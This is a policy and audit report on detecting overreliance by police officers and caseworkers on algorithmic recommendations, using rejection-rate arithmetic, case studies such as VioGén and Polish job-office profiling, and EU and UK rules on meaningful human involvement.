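# Detecting Overreliance on Algorithmic Recommendations by Police Officers and Caseworkers

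## What overreliance is and why agreement with the tool does not prove it

Public authorities increasingly give their staff software that advises on individual decisions. A patrol officer may get a suggestion of which street to visit, or an alert that a passer-by resembles someone on a watchlist. A custody officer may see a reoffending risk level, and a benefits or immigration caseworker may see a fraud flag or a proposed outcome. In this report, a recommendation is any output that points towards a decision, and a frontline officer is the public employee who decides about the person or place. Officers are normally free to reject a recommendation, and the arrangement is based on the assumption that they will do so when it is wrong.

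Overreliance occurs when an officer accepts a wrong recommendation that the officer could have recognised as wrong. To estimate how common this is, organisations usually start with a figure they already have, the rate at which officers agree with the tool. This rate is weak evidence of overreliance because it counts agreement the same way whether officers have stopped checking the tool or have checked it and the tool was right.

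In live facial recognition, for example, a camera system compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and alerts officers on the street to a likely match. An officer then looks at the person and decides whether to stop them. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft by the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cites work by Fussey and Murray as showing that London officers overestimated the technology's reliability. The draft puts the overestimate at "three times more often than was actually justified" but gives no baseline for the comparison, so the finding that officers overestimated reliability is more usable than the figure.

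The same draft has an example from casework, based on research by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zielenska. Staff at Polish public employment offices could correct the profiles that an algorithm assigned to unemployed people, but they rarely did. The researchers found a reason that had little to do with trust in the algorithm. The staff handbook explained that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff that the ministry would check corrections and that they would have to explain themselves. The low correction rate therefore does not show whether staff believed the profiles or thought some were wrong and left them alone to avoid trouble.

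### Complacency, bias and reliance

Automation complacency is checking a tool less because one expects it to be right. It occurs before the decision, when a caseworker opens fewer documents or a patrol officer glances at a face instead of studying it. Automation bias is giving a tool's output more weight than the other evidence warrants. Either can occur without the other. A caseworker who reads the whole file, finds that it contradicts the risk score and follows the score anyway is biased but not complacent.

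Definitions of automation bias vary a little. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens defines it as a tendency to overestimate how well algorithms perform, which makes it a belief. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, emphasizes how outputs frame a person's choices. A record of decisions doesn't directly show what a person believes about a tool or how much weight they give its recommendations.

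Overreliance differs from complacency and bias because it is something an officer does in a particular case. A complacent officer does not overrely on the tool in a year when it makes no mistakes. The Polish adviser who knowingly lets a wrong profile stand does overrely on it, despite being neither complacent nor biased. Training officers to be sceptical of algorithms will therefore not help those who are already sceptical and afraid of the ministry.

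Accepting a mistaken recommendation is overreliance only if the officer could have recognised the mistake. The Dutch draft gives the example of an algorithm that flags an exceptionally high amount as possible fraud when somebody has merely misplaced a comma. A human reader would see the typing error at once, so accepting the flag is overreliance. The draft also mentions an address field that is empty because the person's home address is protected. A caseworker who can look up the reason should catch the mistake. If the system doesn't give the caseworker access to the reason, the decision is still bad, but whoever designed the process is at fault.

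Underreliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens discusses a related attitude called algorithmic aversion, in which people underestimate an algorithm even when they know that it is more accurate. An officer can have high rates of both overreliance and underreliance, as in the worked example below, so a high rate of one does not imply a low rate of the other.

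Researchers on automation also distinguish errors of commission from errors of omission. An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation, as when an officer stops the wrong man because the camera flagged him. An error of omission is missing something because the tool did not flag it, as when an officer walks past a wanted woman because no alert sounded, even though her photograph was in the morning briefing.

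Omissions are much harder to count. If a tool assigns a level to every case, a mistaken "low" appears in the records as a recommendation the officer accepted. If a tool only raises alerts, the records have no entry for an alert it should have raised, so a tally of accepted and rejected alerts contains no omissions. The Dutch draft suggests adding randomly chosen people to those the algorithm selects for further review, so that staff cannot trust the selection blindly. These random cases would also give an auditor a sample of people the algorithm did not select.

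### Four outcomes and two officers

A recommendation is right or wrong, and an officer accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation is right** | Correct acceptance | False rejection (underreliance) |
| **Recommendation is wrong** | Missed error (overreliance, if the officer could have recognised it) | Caught error |

Several rates follow from the table. The rejection rate, which many sources call the override rate, is the share of all recommendations that officers decide against, and the acceptance rate is the remainder. The tool error rate is the share of recommendations that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that officers reject, and the false rejection rate is the share of right recommendations they reject.

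Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong. Officer A rejects 60 of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Officer B rejects 8 of the wrong ones and 72 of the right ones.

| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 100) | 60 | 8 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 900) | 20 | 72 |
| Rejection rate | 8% | 8% |
| Catch rate | 60% | 8% |
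| False rejection rate | 2.2% | 8% |
| Share of errors accepted | 40% | 92% |

A and B look identical on a management dashboard that displays only the rejection rate, but only A is a useful check on the tool. B rejects 8% of the wrong recommendations and 8% of the right ones, as would be expected from rejecting 8% at random without looking at the cases. If each decision has only two options, rejecting a wrong recommendation produces a right decision, and rejecting a right one produces a wrong decision. The tool would then make 100 wrong decisions on its own, compared with 60 under A (40 missed errors and 20 false rejections) and 164 under B.

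The reason the rejection rate hides this is that it mixes two quantities:

rejection rate = (tool error rate × catch rate) + ((1 − tool error rate) × false rejection rate)

A's rejection rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.022, and B's is 0.10 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.08, both about 0.08. An auditor who knows the rejection rate and the tool's error rate has one equation with two unknowns, and in this example the catch rate could be anything from zero to 80%. Usually the auditor does not know the tool's error rate either. If only 10 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, an officer who accepted 99% of them might have made no mistakes, while an officer who rejected 8% would have rejected at least 70 correct ones. Spanish police keep the risk level proposed by VioGén, their tool for gender violence cases, in the great majority of cases, but that does not settle whether they rely on it too much.

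In a briefing, the EDPS presents police use of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool as a classic case of automation bias. Durham Constabulary in England deployed the tool in 2017 to rate suspects as low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision about custody or rehabilitation and "frequently followed the algorithm's recommendation". This may well have been automation bias, but the example includes no count of wrong ratings and no estimate of how often the officers would have reached the same view unaided (their baseline agreement with the tool). Conscientious officers with a fairly good tool would also have followed it frequently.

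The same briefing contains a better-supported example from medicine. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested classifications from an AI system, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong. The result supports a claim about bias because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and could look at those separately.

A missed error counts as overreliance only if the officer had a fair chance of seeing it. Suppose that 30 of the 100 wrong recommendations were impossible to recognise from anything the officers could consult. Officer A missed 40 errors, of which at most 30 were unrecognisable, so A overrelied in at least 10 cases. Officer B missed 92 and overrelied in at least 62. A fair target for the catch rate in that office would be 70%, and A would be close to it. The catch rate must also be considered alongside the false rejection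 rate, since an officer who rejects every recommendation catches every error. Methods from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, can combine the two rates.

### What counts as a wrong recommendation

Somebody must decide which 100 recommendations were wrong before doing this arithmetic. An auditor can judge them against later events, expert opinion or a legal rule. The choice of standard affects the results more than one might expect.

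Later outcomes don't depend on anyone's opinion, and they work well for judging some tools. A facial recognition alert is correct if the person is the one on the watchlist, and officers can confirm that on the spot with an identity check. But they can check only the people they stop, so most of the alerts they reject stay unverified.

Outcomes can show that a risk tool's ratings are inaccurate for a whole group of people much more easily than they can show that one recommendation was wrong. If the designers expect 5 in every 100 suspects rated low risk to reoffend, and 5 do, the ratings were accurate, even though each of those 5 cases may look like an error. Custody decisions also limit what outcomes can show, because a suspect held on a "high risk" rating has no opportunity to reoffend in the community, so nobody learns whether the rating was right.

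Expert review avoids the wait for outcomes and the problem of missing ones. Experienced colleagues or an outside panel decide the same cases from the file, and a recommendation counts as wrong if it differs from their decision. The reviewers should not see the tool's output, or they may rely on it too. But experts make mistakes and disagree with each other, which distorts the figures in a particular direction.

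Suppose the panel reviewing the same two officers spots all 100 real errors but also mislabels 5% of the right recommendations as wrong. That adds 45 false errors, for a total of 145. If the panel's mistakes are unrelated to the officers' decisions, A will have rejected one of those 45, so A's measured catch rate is 61 out of 145, or 42%, instead of 60%. B's stays at 8%. An unreliable panel therefore lowers the careful officer's measured catch rate much more than the careless officer's. Having two reviewers judge each case separately, and reporting how often they agree, gives at least some idea of how large this effect is.

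Where a legal rule applies, it is the clearest standard for judging a recommendation. If the regulations exclude a certain kind of income from a benefits calculation and the tool included it, the recommendation is wrong, and an auditor can establish this without convening a panel or waiting a year to see the outcome. But much of what frontline officers decide, such as whether a child is safe at home or which street to patrol at midnight, requires judgement, and a rule will at most exclude some of the answers. An auditor who counts only breaches of rules will find few errors in such work and may overestimate how good the tool is.

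The standards can also disagree about the same recommendation. Suppose a tool recommends release, a panel reading the file would have released the person too, and the person commits a serious offence the next week. The recommendation was wrong judged by the outcome, but sound given the information available. For measuring overreliance, the panel's judgment is probably more useful, because the definition depends on what the officer could have recognised at the time. That favours expert review of the file as it stood on the day of the decision, with legal rules used wherever they give a definite answer and outcomes used to check the experts' accuracy. The auditor has to choose the standard before looking at what the officers did, because otherwise it is too easy to call a recommendation wrong just because a respected officer rejected it.

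### Why the law makes this a duty

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts such decisions by the police. These restrictions don't apply if a human is involved in the decision, but European guidelines quoted by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) require the involvement to be meaningful and more than "a token gesture".

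The EU's Court of Justice tightened this in a case about Schufa, a German credit-scoring company. According to a Dutch senate paper (Eerste Kamer, 2025), the court ruled that a decision counts as automated if it depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even when a human makes the final decision. The EDPS, while disclaiming any legal interpretation, similarly argues that a process is in effect automated if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that an organisation should presume this is happening where people rely heavily on recommendations.

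"Depends mainly" is a claim about causes, which is hard to prove from agreement alone. Both officers' decisions match the tool's recommendations in 92% of cases, so a regulator who looked only at how closely decisions track the scores could not tell which officer was making their own decisions.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on their outputs (automation bias). These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and, as the National Law Review reported, postponed the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the new date also applies to migration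 systems and is fixed whether or not technical standards are ready. High-risk systems that enter service before the deadline generally fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules cover systems intended for public authorities.

Section 50A of the UK's Data Protection Act, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), defines a police force's decision as solely automated if it is made without "meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing that involvement must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The section has applied in full since 5 February 2026, and a parallel rule in the UK GDPR covers most caseworkers.

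The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on that parallel rule on 31 March 2026. Under the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the person involved should review the decision before it takes effect, consider the relevant data, understand the system's limitations and have the authority to change the result. This applies to every decision, so spot checks are not enough, and the organisation should record what that person did. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO still presented the text as a draft in June. Police forces cannot simply adopt it, because the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) refers them to separate guidance on law enforcement.

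EPIC, an American privacy organisation, objected that the narrow scope leaves "a massive loophole" for people who act solely on the tool's conclusion. The ICO's criteria close it in principle, since somebody who merely confirms an output has not considered the relevant data, but in practice a great deal depends on evidence. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* reports that when the ICO looked at recruitment, many employers described their tools as decision support where there was often no meaningful human involvement. The criteria also mostly concern conditions such as training and authority. Officer B could have both, and has 80 rejections on file as evidence.

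The Dutch authority's consultation draft of March 2025 went further towards measurement. It recommended tracking how often staff reject the algorithm's outcome, as a starting point for further investigation, and introducing misleading outputs to see whether staff detect them. The final version followed on 23 July 2025 and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025), calls for monitoring override rates. It is guidance, and neither it nor the British draft sets a rejection rate that would count as sufficient.

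In August 2025 the regulator asked the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, for a plan to bring its risk selection into line with the law. According to the tax authority's published response, one of the regulator's concerns was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet demonstrate that it did.

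## Rejection rates: how to compute them and what a low rate shows

An auditor computes a rejection rate by dividing the number of recommendations officers decided against by the number they could have decided against. Auditors tend to compute this figure first because the records usually already exist. It is easy to make mistakes in the calculation, mostly in the denominator.

Suppose a tool in a benefits office issues 10,000 recommendations a year. The software carries out 6,000 of them automatically because the sums are small, and caseworkers decide the other 4,000, of which they reject 80. The rejection rate is 0.8% if the 80 rejections are divided by all 10,000 recommendations, and 2% if they are divided by the 4,000 that caseworkers could have rejected. Only the 2% rate measures how often caseworkers reject the recommendations they review. The 0.8% rate would fall if the office automated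 another thousand small payments, even if caseworkers behaved as before.

Some cases that should be excluded are harder to spot. If officers may raise a risk level but not lower it, they cannot reject a recommendation of the highest level. A trainee's account may lack the option to reject. A local manager may have forbidden rejections even though the software allows them. Cases of this last kind belong in a separate count, because the officers were formally able to reject and their own organisation stopped them. Dropping these cases would make the organisation look better than it is.

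Auditors also have to decide what counts as a rejection in the numerator. If a supervisor changes the outcome a week later, the officer accepted the recommendation and somebody else rejected it. If a payslip arrives after the tool has run, a caseworker may change the outcome while agreeing that the tool was right on the old information. If a tool has several levels, a shift from low to medium counts as one rejection, the same as a shift from low to extreme. An officer who asks for more documents hasn't accepted or rejected anything yet. Auditors can reasonably treat these cases differently, but they should use the same rules every month and publish the counts along with the percentage so that others can recalculate it.

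### The ceiling on the catch rate

With the right denominator, a rejection rate can put a ceiling on how many of the tool's errors the officers caught. Write R for the rejection rate, e for the tool error rate, d for the catch rate and f for the false rejection rate. The relation behind the two-officer example is then:

R = e·d + (1 − e)·f

The second term is the share of all recommendations that were right and that officers rejected anyway. It cannot be negative, so R is at least as large as e·d. Dividing by e gives:

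d ≤ R/e

Suppose the tool in the benefits office is wrong in 10% of the 4,000 cases, which is 400 errors. The caseworkers rejected only 80 recommendations. Even if all 80 were wrong, the caseworkers caught only a fifth of the errors and accepted the other 320 wrong recommendations. An auditor can calculate this without reviewing any of the 80 files.

A rejection rate above the error rate does not limit how many errors the reviewers could have caught. If the caseworkers had rejected 15% of the recommendations, they might have caught every error or none. To prove from a low rejection rate that officers missed errors, an auditor must therefore know the error rate from another source and find that the rejection rate is below it.

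The rejection rate and the error rate have to cover the same cases. An auditor who compared the 0.8% rejection rate with the 10% error rate would conclude that the caseworkers caught at most 8% of the errors, when the correct maximum is 20%.

The error rate is usually an estimate as well. Say a panel reviews a random 200 of the 4,000 recommendations and finds 20 wrong. The 95% confidence interval for the tool error rate is about 6.6% to 14.9%, which puts the ceiling on the catch rate between 13% and 30%. An evaluator can safely conclude that the caseworkers caught no more than 30% of the errors, which is still bad. A larger sample would narrow the interval but would not correct the panel's mistakes. If the panel mislabels 5% of the right recommendations as wrong, as in the two-officer example, the calculated ceiling is about 14%, below the 20% that the caseworkers may really have caught.

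Some of the 320 or more missed errors may also have been impossible to recognise from the file, and those don't count as overreliance.

### VioGén and the 95% figure

When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police in most of Spain use a system called VioGén to assess how likely she is to suffer it again. An officer fills in a form of risk indicators, the software adds up the weighted answers and assigns a risk level, and the level determines the minimum protection the police must provide. The EDPS writes that "an external audit" found that officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases, which would be a rejection rate of 5%.

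The footnote cites *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), which Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, wrote with the help of a foundation of domestic violence survivors. The audit took the 95% figure from Zurita Bayona's 2014 doctoral thesis. Eticas could not check the figure because the Interior Ministry turned down its request for the data behind the system.

Eticas also defines the figure inconsistently, twice as the share of cases in which the automatic level stayed the same and once as the share of officers who decided not to change it. These are different quantities. For example, if 100 officers make 100 assessments each, and 95 of them never change a level while the other five change one in ten, the rejection rate is 0.5%. If all 100 officers instead change one level in twenty, the rate is 5%, but no officer leaves every level unchanged. The share of cases seems the more likely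 meaning, and the EDPS read it that way.

The figure is also old. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book on the VioGén forms, dates the end of version 3.1 of the initial form to 13 September 2016. A thesis from 2014 can only have dealt with that version or an earlier one. Eticas examined version 5.0, in use since March 2019, which has 35 indicators and an additional scale for the risk of homicide. So in September 2025 the EDPS was quoting a figure about a form that the police had stopped using nine years earlier.

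Under the protocol that Eticas audited, officers could raise a level but not lower it. Officers who thought a level was too high had to accept it, so doing so was not overreliance. The calculation should therefore use only the levels that were too low. If 3% of all levels were too low, a rejection rate of 5% is high enough for officers to have corrected every one. If 10% were too low, officers corrected at most half of them, and if 20% were, at most a quarter.

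Eticas could not determine which of these is closest to the truth. Its statistical analysis used court records of 126 women whose partners or former partners killed them after they had reported violence. Such a sample can be used to estimate how often women who were later killed had received no protection, but not the share of all levels that were too low, because it leaves out everyone who survived. The system's developers had better data from following a sample of 3,907 cases for several months to see where new violence occurred. This is a reasonable way to test whether higher levels go with more violence, but a poor way to count wrong levels, since police protection prevents some of the attacks that would have shown a high level to be right.

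There is reason to suspect that some levels were too low. According to Eticas, the developers set the cut-off points partly to avoid missing women at risk and partly to match the protection required to the resources available. A shortage of officers could therefore push levels down regardless of the danger to the woman. Eticas also interviewed 31 women who had been through the system, and more than 80% described problems with the form, such as ambiguous questions or having to answer while in shock. Eticas found the women through a survivors' network and does not generalise from so few. An officer interviewing a woman is well placed to notice that she is too shaken to answer properly, so the officer could often have recognised errors that arise this way.

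Officers also help produce the automatic level by filling in the VioGén form, so an officer who keeps that level is partly agreeing with their own answers. The book on the forms reports an inter-rater reliability of 0.734 for the initial form, so the level depends to some extent on who completes it. Agreement with VioGén is therefore weaker evidence of deference than agreement with a tool that gets its data from elsewhere.

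One court case seems to conflict with the rule that officers could only raise a level. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a judgment of 30 September 2020 in which the Audiencia Nacional, a national court, found against the Interior Ministry because the Guardia Civil had failed to protect a woman properly after she reported her husband. The algorithm had rated her risk as low, but the officers made no further inquiries and recorded it as "no apreciado" (no risk detected), one level lower. Perhaps the assessment predated the rule, or the rule had exceptions. If officers could still lower levels when Zurita Bayona gathered the data, some of the 5% were reductions, and officers raised fewer than 5% of the levels. The case also shows that a rejection is not necessarily a sign of good oversight, since these officers departed from the recommendation without making further inquiries.

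### What VioGén-2 changed

The ministry has given outside auditors little help. Eticas asked it for information and a meeting in 2018, and got the meeting only after enlisting a member of parliament. Eticas later offered to do a free, confidential internal audit and says that officials welcomed the offer but did not act on it. The ministry's security department, the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad, introduced a new protocol and a new platform, VioGén-2, in *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). In this order, the ministry ties the accuracy of the tools closely to the quality of the data that officers enter, and it calls for expert, proactive and rigorous work at that stage.

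The new protocol took effect on 30 June 2025. In both initial and follow-up assessments, officers can only raise the level, which they do after seeing the automatic result if they have noticed signs of danger that the form doesn't cover. An officer who considers a level too high still has no direct way to say so, and the level comes down only when a later assessment produces a lower one.

VioGén-2 has four levels (low, medium, high and extreme), whereas the old system had a fifth, "no apreciado", below low. Official figures that Eticas reproduces put 45% of active cases in 2021 at "no apreciado" and another 42% at low. Moving a woman from "no apreciado" to low used to count as a rejection, but that step no longer exists. The rejection rate could drop after June 2025 for this reason alone. Whether an auditor excludes the extreme level, which nobody can raise, hardly matters because only 0.02%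 of active cases, or about 14 out of 69,469, were at that level in 2021.

Whether the auditor counts assessments or cases matters more. Under the new protocol, police must reassess an extreme case within 72 hours, a high one within seven days and a medium one within thirty. A case that stays at the high level for four weeks produces about four reassessments. If the officer raised the tool's initial level and accepted the next four, the rejection rate is 20% when counted by assessment and 100% when counted by case.

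Officers who think a level is too low can also act on it without rejecting it. They may redo the initial form as often as necessary within 72 hours, and only the last version becomes the definitive assessment. This is meant to let them replace "don't know" answers with better information, but an officer could also keep revising a doubtful answer until the level rises. The protocol also allows officers to add protective measures beyond those the level requires. The rejection rate does not count either kind of disagreement, but an auditor with access to the system could compare successive versions of the form and count the extra measures.

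The 95% figure is old and second-hand, so a newer rejection rate would be useful. The order's preamble gives the total number of risk assessments since 2007, more than 7,115,000, but not how many of them officers changed. Even a new rate would need to be paired with an estimate of how often the risk levels are too low.

### When rejecting takes more effort than accepting

Raising a woman's risk level in VioGén-2 creates more work for the police. They have to provide the measures that go with the higher level, and they have to reassess a woman at medium risk within 30 days, compared with 60 or 90 at low risk. If a follow-up assessment ends above the previous level, they must also send the result to the court and the prosecutor with a covering letter, which they don't have to do if the level stays the same. These rules make sense for protecting women, but they also make it easier to accept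 a low level than to raise it.

Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Poland's public employment offices sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could correct the category but rarely did, partly because they expected to have to explain themselves. The EDPS says they also had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the system. Some local managers discouraged or banned corrections because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

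The EDPS does not give a correction rate, and a national one could mislead. If managers in half the offices had banned corrections and advisers in the other half corrected 2% of the profiles, the national rate would be 1%, which does not describe either half. An auditor should separate the two groups before drawing conclusions about the advisers, because the low rate in offices with a ban reflects the managers' decision.

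The ceiling d ≤ R/e holds whatever the officers' motives are. If advisers corrected 1% of the profiles and 10% of the profiles were wrong, at least 90% of the wrong profiles went uncorrected. The effect on the unemployed person is the same whether the adviser trusted the algorithm or feared the ministry.

Requiring a written justification to reject a recommendation, but only one click to accept it, can also discourage rejections. The EDPS mentions that operators may have to explain why they rejected an output, but does not suggest the same for accepting one. Written reasons do help developers find faults and give managers something to review. But suppose a caseworker doubts six of every hundred recommendations and each justification takes ten minutes. In a busy week, she may reject only the two worst and accept the other four. Her rejection rate is then 2%, although she doubted 6% of the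 recommendations.

Operators also often risk more blame for overriding a correct recommendation than for accepting a wrong one, since in the second case they can at least point to the software. The EDPS notes that operators may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences, particularly if the recommendation later turns out to have been correct.

An organisation can measure how much requiring a written reason for rejections lowers the rejection rate by letting caseworkers reject with one click in a random half of cases. If they reject 5% of recommendations in that half and 2% in the other, the requirement is preventing about three rejections per hundred recommendations. Requiring a reason for acceptances as well may seem fairer, and may be the better permanent arrangement, but it is harder to interpret as a test. Caseworkers who have to justify an acceptance may also read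 the file more closely, so the rejection rate could rise for that reason or because rejecting no longer takes more work than accepting.

### Splitting the rate by recommendation, officer and month

A single rejection rate for a whole organisation averages over cases that officers treat very differently. In the earlier example of the benefits office, with 4,000 recommendations, 400 errors and 80 rejections, the tool might recommend either "no further check" or "investigate".

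| Recommendation | Number | Wrong | Rejected | Most errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further check | 3,600 | 360 | 8 | 8 |
| Investigate | 400 | 40 | 72 | 40 |
| Total | 4,000 | 400 | 80 | 48 |

The caseworkers rejected only 0.2% of "no further check" recommendations but 18% of "investigate" recommendations. Splitting the rate this way also lowers the maximum number of errors they could have caught. Based on the totals alone, they could have caught 80 of the 400 errors with their 80 rejections. But 72 of those rejections were of "investigate" recommendations, and only 40 "investigate" recommendations were wrong. The caseworkers therefore caught at most 48 errors, or 12%, and at least 32 of their rejections overturned a correct recommendation.

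The rejection rate is worth splitting by the tool's output first, if the sample of reviewed cases is large enough to estimate an error rate for each type of output. In VioGén, about 87% of the active cases in 2021 were at the two lowest risk levels, so an overall rejection rate would mostly reflect how officers handle those cases. An auditor would learn little from it about the women in the greatest danger.

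Comparisons between individual officers run into small numbers. If twenty caseworkers share the 4,000 cases equally, each has 200 and rejects four on average. Wilson's formula gives a usable confidence interval even for counts this small. For a rejection rate p among n recommendations, the limits of the 95% interval are:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

| Rejections out of 200 | Rejection rate | 95% interval |
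|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% to 1.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| 9 | 4.5% | 2.4% to 8.3% |

The caseworker with nine rejections probably rejects more readily than the one with none, but neither is clearly different from the colleague with four. A manager who looks for the lowest figure will also tend to find one that is low by chance. If all twenty caseworkers had the same 2% chance of rejecting any recommendation, there would still be about a 30% chance that at least one rejected nothing all year. The formula treats the cases as unrelated, so the interval should be wider if, for example, one caseworker's nine rejections all concern members of the same two families.

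Monthly rejection rates for individual caseworkers are nearly useless at this volume. Each caseworker sees about 17 recommendations a month, so one who rejects 2% of them will have no rejections in about seven months out of ten. The whole office sees about 333 a month and can expect six or seven rejections at that rate, which is enough to detect a large change but not a small one.

Monthly figures for an office are still useful around events that might have changed how people work, such as a software update or staff cuts. Eticas cites Estévez Mendoza's observation that Spanish officers relied more on VioGén's automatic levels when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, and says it had no data on how workload affects women's protection. An auditor could easily take a first look at that question by comparing the monthly rejection rate with the monthly caseload, but would have to check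 that the mix of cases had not changed as well.

The mix of cases also affects comparisons between officers and between units. A senior caseworker who takes disputed files would be expected to reject recommendations more often than a colleague who handles routine renewals. If the office assigns files at random, the comparison is fair. Otherwise, the auditor should compare officers on the same type of recommendation and ask what each unit's manager has told staff about rejecting recommendations before attributing a difference in rates to judgement.

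### Why a target rate invites token rejections

The Dutch data protection authority's draft recommended the rejection rate only as a starting point for further investigation, and there are good reasons not to use it for more than that. Managers may be tempted to set a minimum rejection rate, because a very low one looks bad to a regulator.

Suppose the benefits office tells every caseworker to reject at least 5% of recommendations. A caseworker with four rejections among 200 cases needs six more. She might have to read dozens of files in full to find six more real errors, but she could meet the target in a few minutes by rejecting six recommendations in cases where little depends on the outcome.

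A caseworker could even meet the target by rejecting 5% of recommendations at random. Like Officer B, she would then make more wrong decisions than the tool alone. If the tool is wrong in 10% of cases and each decision has only two possible outcomes, she would make 14 wrong decisions in every hundred instead of 10.

Token rejections also weaken the evidence of overreliance. If an office rejects 2% of recommendations and the tool is wrong 10% of the time, an auditor can prove that caseworkers missed at least 80% of the errors. If token rejections raise the rejection rate to 5%, the auditor can prove only that caseworkers missed at least half, even if they catch hardly any more errors than before.

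The right number of rejections also depends on the tool. If an update cuts the tool's error rate to 1%, a caseworker who keeps meeting the 5% target has to overturn at least four correct recommendations in every hundred. A maximum rejection rate would stop officers from correcting a tool that had got worse, and the Polish managers who banned corrections had in effect set a maximum of zero.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, offers some evidence of how staff respond to numerical targets in this kind of work. Its system compared the income that welfare recipients had reported with tax records and generated debt notices from the discrepancies. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, influenced by internal policies and performance targets that put volume ahead of accuracy. A minimum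 rejection rate would reward staff for rejecting recommendations, rather than for accepting them as those targets did, but it would give them no more reason to read the file.

An auditor who suspects gaming can look for patterns in the rejections. They may cluster in the last days of the month, or a whole team may finish just above the threshold. Officers may paste the same sentence into every justification, or change levels by a single step when the change has no practical effect. These patterns don't prove gaming, since honest officers also catch up on paperwork at the end of the month.

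An unusually high or low rejection rate is better treated as a reason to draw a random sample of the officer's files. The sample should include accepted recommendations, and someone who cannot see the tool's output should decide the cases again. An officer can't do well on this check just by rejecting more recommendations.

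## What decision logs in casework reveal

An auditor needs the decision log to tell whether a caseworker looked at the evidence before agreeing with the tool. The log is a time-stamped record of what the tool showed, what the caseworker opened and changed, and what the caseworker decided. Having someone re-decide a sample of files shows only whether the caseworker's decisions were right.

### What a log should record

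| Field | What an auditor uses it for |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Telling a change in the tool from a change in the staff |
| Output and confidence shown | Knowing what the caseworker saw on the screen |
| Time shown | Finding out whether the caseworker read the file before or after seeing the recommendation |
| Documents opened, with times | Checking whether the caseworker could have seen the relevant evidence |
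| Inputs changed, with old and new values | Finding disagreement that ended in a new recommendation |
| Decision | Counting acceptances and rejections |
| Reason | Comparing the stated grounds with the documents opened |
| Time decided | Calculating how long the review took |

The log below is invented. A caseworker is renewing a housing benefit, and the claimant's file contains five documents.

| Time | Event | Detail |
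|---|---|---|
| 10:02:10 | Case opened | Caseworker 17, five documents |
| 10:02:14 | Recommendation shown | Version 4.2, "stop payment", confidence 61% |
| 10:02:40 | Document opened | March payslip |
| 10:03:25 | Document closed | March payslip |
| 10:03:40 | Input changed | Monthly income, from 2,140 to 1,240 |
| 10:03:43 | Recommendation shown | Version 4.2, "continue payment", confidence 88% |
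| 10:04:05 | Decision | "Continue payment", reason: "income checked" |

The tool's recommendation appeared four seconds after the caseworker opened the case, so she saw it before any evidence. Its confidence of 61% gave her a reason to look more closely. She opened one of the five documents, a payslip, for 45 seconds, which is long enough to read it. She then changed the income figure, the tool ran again, and she accepted the new recommendation 22 seconds later. The whole case took just under two minutes.

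An auditor who counts rejections would class this case as an acceptance. If the payslip shows 1,240 and somebody had typed the digits in the wrong order, the caseworker caught an error that would have cost the claimant the benefit. If the payslip shows 2,140, she entered a false income to get the result she wanted. The log is the same either way, so the auditor has to check the payslip.

### Review time and unopened documents

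The simplest sign of overreliance is a decision made faster than anyone could have read the file. Suppose a renewal file contains 2,400 relevant words, and nobody in the office can read more than 400 words a minute. Reviewing the file then takes at least six minutes. A caseworker who decides in 90 seconds can have read at most 600 words, a quarter of the relevant text.

The share of decisions that took less than the minimum is more useful than the average time, which can hide rushed decisions. An average of eight minutes could mean that half the decisions took one minute and the other half fifteen. The auditor should also add up all the time the caseworker had the case open, across all days and both before and after the recommendation appeared. Otherwise someone who read the file carefully on Monday and decided on Tuesday will look careless.

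Each type of decision needs its own minimum review time. The EDPS points out that it takes less time to confirm that a photograph shows a person driving than to judge whether it shows an offence. Organisations will mostly have to work out these minimums themselves. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) reports that existing research gives no concrete answer about which forms of human oversight suit benefits work.

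Short reviews can have innocent explanations. The caseworker may have printed the file, discussed it with a colleague who had read it, or dealt with the same claimant a month before. Long reviews are even weaker evidence, because a case may stay open for twenty minutes while the caseworker is on the phone about something else. If managers make the minimum review time a target, they should expect more cases to be left open this way.

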